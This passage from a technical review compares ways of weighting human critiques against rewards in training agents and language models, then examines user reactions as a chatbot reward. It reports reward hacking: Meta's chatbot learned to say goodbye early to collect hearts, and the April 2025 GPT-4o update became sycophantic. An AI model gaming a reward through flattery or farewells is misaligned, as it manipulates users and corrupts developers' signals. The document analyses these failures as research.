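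The conclusion depends on the reward being unbiased. Suppose instead that the reward comes from a reward model with errors of its own, which are independent of the trainer's, average out to zero across cases and have a typical size $B$. The best share becomes

$$k^{*} = \frac{V + B^2}{V + B^2 + v + b^2}$$

With $B = 2$ and $V = 0.1$, the share is 0.45 instead of 0.02. Critiques should then keep nearly half the influence no matter how long training lasts.

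In practice nobody knows $b$, because measuring it would require knowing how good the actions really are. The methods in use can be understood as ways to guess these quantities or to avoid needing them.

### Fixed weights and annealing

A fixed weight is the simplest choice and the usual one for language models. EnGRICH keeps $w$ at 0.5 throughout training. A fixed weight is easiest to justify when training is short or when the reward has lasting errors that critiques can correct.

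Annealing the weight on critique is suitable when the reward is trustworthy. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 each episode, which halves it in about 34 episodes and leaves 13% of it after 100 and 0.004% after 500.

If every episode in the illustration provides one independent estimate with variance 10, the variance after $n$ episodes is $10/n$, and the best weight is $2/n$. Geometric annealing follows a different schedule. A weight that starts at 2 and shrinks by 2% per episode is still 0.27 after 100 episodes, when the best value is 0.02, and it drops below the best value after about 280 episodes. Geometric annealing therefore gives the critique too much weight for too long and then too little, although by then the critique hardly matters.

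A bigger problem is that a preset rate assumes a preset speed of learning, as the results on the larger Frogger board showed.

Lowering a weight also doesn't undo what the agent has already learned from it. In the 2011 experiments, two of the researchers trained Mountain Car agents live for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of ordinary learning. The weight then decayed by a factor of 0.9998 per step, which reduced it to about a tenth over 100 episodes. Agents with reward shaping improved while the trainer was active, but their performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues attribute this to the value estimates, which were still being updated from one another's predictions of future approval. The weight had fallen to roughly a third by the time performance collapsed, but the inflated values remained.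 Action biasing beat SARSA alone at all three starting times.

### Trying several weights and keeping the best

Judah and colleagues considered a schedule for λ, as in earlier work on supervised actor-critic learning, but rejected it because the best value varied so widely with the user, the task and the quality of the data that no schedule suited everyone. A user who gives 33 careful labels needs a different value from one who gives 115 careless ones, and the kind of user isn't known in advance.

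Their alternative is the search described earlier, which fits a policy at each of 11 evenly spaced values of λ and keeps the policy with the highest average score in test battles. The system repeats the search after every critique session, so λ can rise or fall as the data change. This method doesn't need an estimate of the trainer's bias or require the two terms to have comparable scales. It can also select λ = 1 if the marks are useless, or λ = 0 if the agent has learned nothing from practice.

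The evenly spaced grid misses some plausible weights. Its nine values of λ between the extremes correspond to values of $w$ from 0.11 to 9. For the user with 33 labels, the two terms have equal ranges when $w$ is about 17, which falls between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, where the grid has no points. Spacing the values evenly on a logarithmic scale of $w$ would cover more of the plausible range with the same number of fits.

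Testing also takes time and adds noise. The user study's practice stages, including the fitting, took 3 to 7 minutes, while the user waited. The highest of 11 noisy averages usually overstates how good that policy is. If all 11 policies were equally good and each average had a standard error of 30 hit points, the winner would appear about 48 points better than it really was. The choice of λ would then be random and could change from one session to the next.

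This may be part of why some participants complained that the policy after practice was poor and did not seem to reflect their earlier critiques. Judah and colleagues attribute such cases partly to too little practice. Selecting λ anew each time could also let a policy fitted mostly to the reward replace one that had followed the user's critiques.

The procedure works because refitting a policy to stored data takes little compute. Judah and colleagues say it is unclear how a learner that updates continuously could do the same. For a language model, testing 11 values of the weight would require 11 training runs, which helps explain why researchers usually settle for one value.

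### Weights that depend on the state

A single weight treats all situations alike, but a trainer may have commented on one part of a task a hundred times and never on another. For live training, Knox and Stone therefore compute a separate weight at every step. The agent describes its situation with features $f_i$ between 0 and 1, each of which is high in one region of the task. Every feature has a trace $e_i$, also between 0 and 1, that records how recently the trainer was active there. The weight is

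$$w(s,a) = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $c$ is the maximum. While the trainer is training, each trace rises by $0.2 f_i$ per step, up to 1. At other times all traces shrink by a constant factor.

For example, if three features have the values 1, 0.5 and 0 and their traces are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the fraction is $(0.8 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.67$. With $c = 100$, the weight is 67. The third trace has no effect because the agent isn't in that region.

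The 2011 version raises a trace to the full value of its feature after one signal from the trainer. The 2012 version builds it up more slowly, so the policy learned from reward controls the agent's actions at first. A trainer who arrives late can then see what the agent already does well and criticise the rest.

Knox and Stone chose high maximum weights so that the agent would visibly respond to its trainer. For action biasing, $c$ was 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole. Predicted approval usually lay between −2 and 2, so in Mountain Car it could shift an action's value by up to 200, which is larger in magnitude than the agent's initial estimate of −120. In a freshly trained region, the agent therefore nearly always followed the trainer's view. For control sharing in Mountain Car, $c$ was 2. The probability of using the approval model was capped at 1, so every action came from that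 model until the fraction fell below a half.

Rosenstein and Barto's robot-arm method also varies the weight by state, giving the supervisor control wherever the arm has little experience. In the terms of the illustration, their rule depends only on $V$, the uncertainty of the reward estimate, while Knox and Stone's depends only on $v$, the uncertainty of the approval model. Policy shaping uses both within each state, but it needs an assumed error rate for the trainer.

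Knox and Stone also describe a rule by Sridharan, who tested it on a simulated football task in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. The rule raises the approval model's weight when that model and the learned action values favor the same action. Such agreement is some evidence that the trainer is reliable, so the rule guards against bad advice. But the advice changes little when the two already agree, and the rule lowers its weight in the disagreements where it could have corrected a mistake. Early in learning, the action values are also too inaccurate to be a good test of the advice.

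### Learning the weight

A program can also learn the weight from its consequences. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, do this with two nested problems. In the inner one, the policy maximises a modified reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

where $f$ is the added signal and $z_\phi$ is a learned weight that can differ for every state and action. In the outer problem, the parameters $\phi$ change so that the resulting policy earns more of the original reward $r$. Optimisation with this structure is called bilevel.

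The difficult part is finding out how a change in the weight affects the policy. A simplified version with a single weight $z$ and one training step shows the idea. The policy moves by $\alpha(g_r + z g_f)$, where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients from the reward and the added signal. The effect of $z$ on the return after the step is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \alpha\; g_r' \cdot g_f$$

where $g_r'$ is the reward gradient after the step. The weight rises if the added signal pushes the policy in a direction that also increases reward. With $g_r' = (1, 0)$ and $g_f = (0.5, 1)$ the product is 0.5, so the weight goes up. With $g_f = (-1, 2)$ it is −1, and the weight goes down.

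The weight can become negative, which makes the agent do the opposite of what the signal recommends. Hu and colleagues report that their method uses helpful signals, ignores unhelpful ones and sometimes makes harmful ones useful. Those signals came from hand-written formulas, not from people. Learning the weight is harder with a human trainer, because there are only a few hundred signals to learn from and their meaning may change during training.

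The auxiliary model MetaRM in RM-NLHF can be seen as a mild form of learned weighting. It predicts how much process reward to give a critique, and when the prediction is uncertain, a value near the middle gives the critique part of the bonus. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 removes these partial rewards. With one 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy was 55.5% with continuous predictions and 54.7% with rounded ones. Updating MetaRM with a higher learning rate and two passes per round reduced accuracy to 54.1%, so a learned critique signal can also adapt too fast.

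### Constraints instead of weights

Instead of deciding how many hit points a critique is worth, a designer can require a certain level of agreement and maximise reward within that limit:

$$\max_\theta\; U(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar L(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

where $\bar L$ is the average critique loss per marked state. Judah and colleagues didn't do this, but their loss would suit it. A limit of 0.3 corresponds to a typical chance of about 74% that the policy takes an action the user would approve of, which is easier to judge than a value of λ.

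The weight reappears inside the algorithm, which adjusts it automatically:

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \eta\,(\bar L - \epsilon)\big)$$

If the average loss is 0.5 and the step size $\eta$ is 10, the critique weight $w$ rises by 2. Once the loss is below the limit, $w$ falls, possibly to zero, and the reward determines the rest of the policy's behavior. Any policy that is optimal for a fixed weight is also optimal when the limit on the loss is set to that policy's own loss. A limit is easier to choose than a weight and doesn't depend on the units of the reward. If the marks contradict each other, there may be no policy that meets the limit, and $w$ then grows until the reward has no influence.

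Another option is to rank the signals, so that critiques only settle cases the reward leaves open. Outcome gating comes close to this. EnGRICH proves that a right verdict always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one, whatever the weight, but it also warns that maximising the reward is not the same as maximising accuracy. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time but whose critiques score 0 earns 0.9 on average. At $w = 0.5$, a judge that is right 70% of the time with critiques scoring 0.8 earns $0.7 \times 1.4 = 0.98$, so training would favour the less accurate judge. At $w = 0.3$, the second judge earns 0.87, so training would favour the more accurate one.

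The ranking that trains EnGRICH's checklist writer has no explicit weight between verdicts and human critiques. The reward averages over all pairs of judgements, so the weight depends on how many pairs there are of each kind. With four right and four wrong verdicts, 16 pairs set a right verdict against a wrong one, and up to 12 pair judgements whose verdicts are both right or both wrong, which are ordered by the human's points. With seven right and one wrong, the numbers are 7 and up to 21, so the human critiques can count three times as much as the verdicts.

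### How sensitive the results are

The most systematic test is Knox and Stone (2012). Results at the best weight alone do not show how hard that weight is to find, so they also varied the weight over several orders of magnitude in Mountain Car and cart pole. They compared performance at the worst weight, the width of the range of weights that helped, and whether any weight worked on both tasks.

Action biasing and control sharing ranked highest, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. The order was the same at the best weights. The methods that don't change the value estimates are therefore both more effective and easier to tune, at least on these two small tasks.

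The experiments with brain signals and with language-critique imitation, described earlier, also showed that critiques can help at one weight and do harm at another. Their useful weights, 0.3 and 0.01, differ mostly because the losses and rewards involved have different scales.

For generative reward models, the published comparisons mostly switch the process reward on or off. RM-NLHF limits $w$ to between 0 and 1 but doesn't report the value it used, which makes its gain of about 1.9 points over the outcome reward harder to reproduce. EnGRICH compares $w = 0.5$ with $w = 0$ on the Gemma model:

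| | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy on SCAN-HPD | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| Right verdicts with a flawed critique | 25.8% | 17.1% |

The weight had a much larger effect on the quality of the critiques than on the accuracy of the verdicts. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques by comparing them with human ones. With only two settings tested, we can't tell whether 0.5 is near the best value or whether 0.1 would have done as well. Song and colleagues' main ablations vary parts of their methods such as the baseline and the kind of feedback, but not the feedback-modelling weight of 0.2.

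### Choosing the weight by reward assumes the reward is right

Testing 11 values of λ and learning the weight by bilevel optimisation both use the reward as the final measure of a policy's quality. Critiques can help the agent find a policy with a higher reward, but they can't change that measure.

Suppose a user of the battle game wants the soldiers to guard a bridge, but the game awards no points for that. The user marks every move away from the bridge as bad. A policy that follows the marks scores 90, and one that chases the enemy scores 110. The search keeps the second policy because it scores higher, however many marks the user adds. The learned weight on the critiques would fall for the same reason, and could become negative, in which case the agent would favor the moves the user marked as bad.

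Choosing the weight by reward may be acceptable when the reward is a game score, since the score defines the task. It is riskier with a reward model, because the critiques may point out errors that the policy has learned to exploit. A search by reward would then choose a weight that lets the exploitation continue. In the R-Align experiments, for instance, one of the two policies was collapsing on outside tests while its reward scores rose.

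Choosing the weight by agreement with human critiques has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that the critics are right. The EnGRICH results show how much the criterion can matter, since a person looking only at SCAN-HPD would narrowly prefer setting $w$ to 0, while one looking at flawed critiques would clearly prefer 0.5. A safer basis is a measure that neither signal was trained on, such as new judgements from other people or a program that checks whether an answer followed its instructions.

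## User reactions as an extra reward in deployed chatbots

A heart or thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is about the least informative critique a person can give. It is a single bit that covers the whole answer and gives no reason. Unlike the trainers and annotators in most of the earlier experiments, these users were not hired to judge answers or told what to look for, and they may only be saying thank you. Companies still want these reactions because they come from real users, in large numbers, at almost no cost.

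### Predicting a heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on user reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to pick a "love" heart, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers preferred the heart to the thumbs-up because it tracked later use more closely. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy the chatbot probably both press more hearts and come back more.

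A Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes up to ten turns of conversation plus the latest answer and predicts the probability that the user will react with a heart. It was trained on a million messages, with hearts oversampled to 10% of the data. The other 90% count as negative examples, although most of those users presumably had no complaint. TAMER, by contrast, ignores the times when a trainer gives no feedback.

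For ten earlier chatbot versions that had not trained on the predictions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But the predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, which rarely receive hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy on three rewards: the heart predictor, a helpfulness model based on annotators' preferences, and a safety model. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a drift penalty. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They call the last two settings "10%" and "30%", but the weights then add up to 1.1 and 1.3, so the heart reward's share of the total was 9%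 and 23%, and helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 64% and 54%.

### More hearts, more goodbyes

Meta tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
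| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so the smaller gain is uncertain, though the 28% gain is much more reliable. The smaller gain's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

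Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because only gaps between scores matter in a Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 0.25 points implies annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. Safety got slightly worse at both weights.

The policy learned to hack the reward by saying goodbye early. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. At a reward weight of 0.3, the policy answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes.

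The smaller weight, 0.1, made the hacking harder to notice but did not prevent it. The paper reports visible hacking only at the higher weight, but at 0.1 the share of answers containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, and in one example the policy answered a user's greeting by writing that it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

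But goodbyes can't explain much of the 28%. If messages with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share of messages by 2 percentage points would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from tone. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It's unclear whether cheerfulness is good for people in those conversations. The paper reports no test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy.

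Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when helpfulness is also high, much like outcome gating. In their experiment, the heart reward had its own prompts, so a farewell that ignored the user's question apparently drew no penalty on those prompts. They left this constraint for future work and instead tried several weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Three days later the company began restoring the previous version.

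OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes. The update altered how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

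Two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while a model that predicts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the predicted ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still scores higher, by 1.09 to 1.01. If a different change instead raises the flattering answer's primary reward to 0.9, the frank answer also scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.11 to 1.09.

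OpenAI tested the combined model, but it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

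The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer users an optional early trial. It did not publish the weights on the thumbs reward and the primary reward, or what the primary reward measured. It also did not report retraining the model with one change left out, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

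Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, found that OpenAI's teams blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But the article also contains evidence that this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had made the March version sycophantic.

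One candidate is another kind of user feedback, users' choices between two answers. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025) reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on these choices, which came from comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on them did not improve much on the company's tests of science and reasoning.

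### Too much weight, or the wrong use?

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, treats the episode as mostly a familiar training error. On this reading, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the policy over-optimised against it, and the training setup had grown more complex faster than the tests had. The remedy would be tighter controls and better measurement. OpenAI defends the signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

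Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the remedy has to go further. His *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) complains that OpenAI never promised to stop using binary user feedback as a reward and keep it for assessment only. He worries that a model rewarded enough for pleasing people may develop a general drive to please, which could be very hard to remove with later training. He also worries that OpenAI tests for particular failures after they happen, so the next side effect will need its own test. Meta's example supports this point, since a test for flattery would probably have missed a chatbot that ended conversations too soon.

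The post also quotes the entrepreneur Emmett Shear, who says a model that cheats on users' reactions has learned to manipulate the users, whereas one that cheats on a maths reward may get correct answers by unsound methods.

Using reactions only to evaluate models would not have been enough to prevent the sycophancy in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the sycophantic version stood out among a handful of candidates because live users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. Mowshowitz also objects to relying on such tests. Choosing once among a few finished models still selects for whatever users like, though it puts far less pressure on a flawed signal than thousands of training steps do.

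A compromise would be to learn from thumbs-down alone. Lambert finds those clicks easy to understand as signs of frustration, but is much more suspicious of thumbs-up. But users would probably also mark down appropriate refusals, so this approach would need a separate safety reward. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has reported testing it.

### Evidence since the rollback

The strongest evidence on what users reward comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They ran a classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It flagged conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

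Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the pattern held only for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which still scored above average. Conversations in which users had acted on the model's words or judgements against their own values scored well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. Users therefore give lower ratings when they notice harm, but a reward based on thumbs ratings gives the model no reason to avoid harm they don't notice. The study can't show how the same person would have rated a different reply, and each rating covered a whole conversation.

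Leaving raw user reactions out of training doesn't solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Picking by its score didn't change the share of such replies much. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on an Anthropic preference dataset, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The primary reward can favour agreement too, so a company has to measure sycophancy whether or not it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

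The clearest report from a company that tried user signals again is also from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was engagement, so these researchers had every reason to want user reactions to work. They trained models to predict several signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, and concluded that such models are "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

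- Users skip the thumb on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours wordy answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the topic instead of the answer.
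- The predictor also picks up how satisfied the user was with earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. Their reward model for user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. This failure is weaker evidence about user reactions than the four biases are, because the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences and Nie and colleagues don't separate the contribution of the user signals.

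Meta still makes some use of reactions in training. It uses the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a reply to help rank candidate answers, then trains the model to imitate the best ones. This optimizes for reactions less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because each round can only choose among answers that existing models already give. It still goes further than Mowshowitz wants, since he would use reactions only for assessment.

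OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how to measure it. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December on a memo in which Altman referred to user signals like those used for GPT-4o.

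The case for a small, limited weight is still plausible but largely untested. Han and colleagues varied the weight but did not measure sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues did measure related harms, though not at different weights. An experiment that did both could settle much of the dispute, and OpenAI is in a good position to run it because it has the data and knows the weights it used in April.

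## How much experience and human effort each approach needs

A user can leave a heart in a second, while a useful written critique takes a minute or more. Papers often sum up such differences as "sample efficiency", which usually means only how much practice a learner needs. At least four costs are involved:

- practice, in episodes played or answers sampled;
- human judgements, in labels, comparisons or comments;
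- human time, including time spent watching and waiting;
- computing, including any model that writes or checks critiques.

A method can use less experience or human effort by relying more on another resource. TAMER's Tetris agents needed only a few games, but a person had to watch them play. Language models that learn from another model's critiques need no human time, but the other model has to process their answers.

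### Thirty-three labels against 500 battles

Judah and colleagues varied labels and practice separately by replaying the labels of four people from their user study. These were the best and worst performers on each of two battle maps, so they are not typical. The agent received a quarter, half, three quarters or all of one person's labels and then fought up to 100 practice battles. Its score is the number of hit points the winning side has left, negative if the agent's side lost. The table shows averages over five runs for the full sets of labels.

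| Map | Labels | No practice | 20 battles | 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (reward alone) | −231 | −171 | −79 |
| 1 | 33 from User 4 | 160 | 161 | 161 |
| 1 | 115 from User 3 | −96 | 66 | 93 |
| 2 | none (reward alone) | −211 | −66 | −34 |
| 2 | 36 from User 1 | 21 | 33 | 88 |
| 2 | 91 from User 2 | 64 | 64 | 119 |

After 500 battles, an agent trained on reward alone scored only −7 on the first map and 12, a narrow win, on the second. With User 4's 33 labels, the agent scored far higher before any practice battles, and practice then added almost nothing. User 3 gave more than three times as many labels, but the agent lost until it had practised. The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of how much a person has taught the agent.

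The partial label sets give a rough estimate of how many practice battles extra labels can replace. With 86 of User 3's labels, the agent needed 80 battles to reach a score of 77. With all 115, it reached 78 after 30 battles, so the extra 29 labels replaced about 50 battles. User 2's last 23 labels replaced about 30. User 4's labels don't allow such an estimate, because the agent scored higher with 25 labels and no practice (126) than with 17 labels and 100 battles (99).

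More labels did not always help. Going from 58 to 86 of User 3's labels lowered the agent's score before any practice from −86 to −130, though it recovered after 20 battles. Judah and colleagues suspect that some of the added labels were wrong. They call this the only exception, but their results for User 2 contain a worse one. With 23 of that user's labels, the agent scored −83 after 100 battles, compared with −34 for reward alone. This is surprising because the search over λ could have given the labels no weight. The labels may have already shaped the policy that fought the practice battles, and so the experience the agent learned from. The result could also be noise, since there were only five runs.

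### Half the labels, twice the time

In the user study, ten people who didn't know the system each trained two agents, on different maps. One agent learned from critiques alone for 30 minutes. The other also practised, and its sessions lasted 60 minutes so that the person could give about as much advice. The table shows how many of the ten reached each score.

| Score | Critiques alone | Critiques and practice |
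|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 as printed, 8 by map |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

Judah and colleagues conclude that people did slightly better with critiques alone, but much of the evidence for this comes from an arithmetic mistake. The paper gives 6 out of 10 for the combined system at a score of 50, but its figures for the two maps, 2 out of 4 and 6 out of 6, add up to 8. The researchers also claim an advantage for critiques alone at a score of 100, where their table shows a tie. The remaining differences are one person at a score of 0, one at 50 and two at 80, which could easily be due to chance.

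Still, the simulations suggest that practice should have helped, and it didn't visibly do so. Judah and colleagues offer several reasons. People had to wait during each practice stage, whereas with critiques alone they saw the effect of their advice almost at once. Most of them gave the critique-only system nearly twice as many labels, despite having half the time. Policies that didn't seem to reflect earlier critiques also frustrated people, which probably made their later labels worse. The practice stages were too short to make up for these problems.

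Critiques alone took half as much of a person's time as the combined system for similar results, but the combined system needed roughly half as many labels. If the person could leave while the agent practiced, they could provide fewer labels without having to wait. Judah and colleagues proposed a study in which users check in only from time to time.

Even a click can take a lot of human time. The 33 to 115 labels probably came from the hour-long sessions, in which case each took 31 to 109 seconds on average, including waiting and looking for a moment worth labelling.

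### What a written critique costs

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written critiques on a large scale for *HelpSteer3*. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, about each answer, starting with a fixed phrase about how helpful it was. They could check facts online but could not use a language model. Critiques of code and science questions required people with relevant degrees or experience in software engineering. In all, the project recruited more than 7,000 annotators through two companies.

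Critiques averaged 438 characters, or roughly 70 words. Critiques of code were longer, at 519 characters, probably because annotators could find concrete faults when they checked the code.

Three to five people critiqued each answer. The researchers kept the critiques from the three who agreed most about its helpfulness, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. The training set covers 81,642 answers, so at three per answer it has about 245,000 critiques.

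*MINT* (2023), a benchmark for models that use tools and receive feedback over several turns, timed people writing comments to a model. They averaged 96 seconds per comment, or about $90 per 100 comments at the average US private-sector wage of the time. At that rate, the 245,000 critiques in HelpSteer3 would have taken about 6,500 hours and cost about $220,000. The true cost was probably higher, because the annotators had to meet a minimum length and check facts, some were specialists, and the researchers discarded some of the critiques.

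Preference labels also take a lot of work if the annotators are careful. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected ratings from up to five annotators per sample, kept the three who agreed most, and then had at least two people review each annotation. Annotators have to read both answers whether or not they explain their choice, so the extra time for a critique is mostly spent writing. If reading and choosing take two minutes, for example, and the comment adds 96 seconds, a pair with a critique takes 1.8 times as long as one without.

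That ratio assumes paid annotators. Any written critique is expensive compared with preference labels that cost a developer almost nothing, such as those in LitBench, a creative-writing dataset based on Reddit users' votes.

Human revisions add another round of work. In HelpSteer3, a separate group of annotators rewrote answers to follow the critiques. Early on, many instead changed what they personally disliked, and those tasks had to be redone.

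### How far a few thousand critiques go

*EnGRICH* tested how many human critiques a reward model needs by training with critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of its 60,000 preference pairs. Every pair kept its preference label, so only the number of critiques changed. More critiques consistently improved both the reward model's judgments and the critiques it wrote, and the gains began at the smaller amounts.

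Human critiques helped the checklist writer much more than the verifier, the other auxiliary model. They made the checklists more accurate, but the verifier was about as good without them. People therefore seem most useful for showing what matters in an answer, and a model can do the checking.

It is hard to estimate how much each critique helps. The proper baseline is the run with no human critiques, which still uses checklists and revisions, so EnGRICH's lead of about 3 points over the outcome reward doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. Even against that baseline, going from 0 to 3,000 critiques also adds an initial training stage and help from a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, which turns each critique into a checklist and labels examples for the verifier.

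In the same paper, RC-GRPO almost matched the outcome reward using only the 12,000 pairs that had critiques, and so a fifth as many sampled judgements. This suggests that one pair with a critique did nearly as much as five without. If a critique makes a pair 1.8 times as expensive, it would still be much cheaper than the five. But nobody ran the outcome reward on those 12,000 pairs alone. It might have scored about as well, which would mean the critiques added nothing.

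*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests more directly whether human critiques are needed for every pair. On HelpSteer3, the researchers kept the human critiques for half the pairs and used MetaRM to predict the reward for the other half. This performed about as well as using human critiques for every pair. They caution that this may not hold when the pairs without critiques differ in kind from those with them, as in the main experiment, which added mathematics, code and safety data from other sources.

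### Computing time

Using critiques more economically takes more computing. The same paper breaks down the time for one training step of RM-NLHF.

| Seconds per step | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 156 | 655 |
| RM-NLHF, scoring during sampling | 196 (+26%) | 766 (+17%) |
| RM-NLHF, scoring after sampling | 289 (+85%) | 874 (+33%) |

GPT-5 mini scores the generated critiques by comparing them with human ones, which takes about 115 seconds whatever the size of the reward model. The 32-billion-parameter model needs 376 seconds to write its critiques, so nearly all the scoring can happen in the meantime. The 7-billion-parameter model finishes writing after 95 seconds and then has to wait for the scoring to finish. For the larger model, almost all the remaining overhead comes from MetaRM, which is also a 32-billion-parameter model and takes 197 seconds per step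 to update and run.

These percentages exclude the cost of using GPT-5 mini. A full run of 1,200 steps could require up to about 540,000 comparisons, with 256 pairs per step, eight critiques per pair and human critiques for 22% of the pairs.

The paper compares the two methods after the same number of steps, which favours RM-NLHF, the slower one. In the time RM-NLHF takes for 1,200 steps with a 7B model, training on the outcome reward alone could complete about 1,500. It is unknown whether the extra 300 steps would close any of the accuracy gap.

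EnGRICH needs many more model calls. For each pair, the outcome reward requires eight judgements. EnGRICH adds three or four checklists, 32 checks by the verifier and sometimes a revision. Most of these calls produce only a short list of labels, and the paper reports a total overhead comparable to RM-NLHF's. Its timings exclude the initial training of the two auxiliary models and the work Qwen3.7-Max did for it. After training, neither method needs its auxiliary models, so a finished reward model takes about as much compute to run as one trained on outcomes alone.

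### What the text adds to "incorrect"

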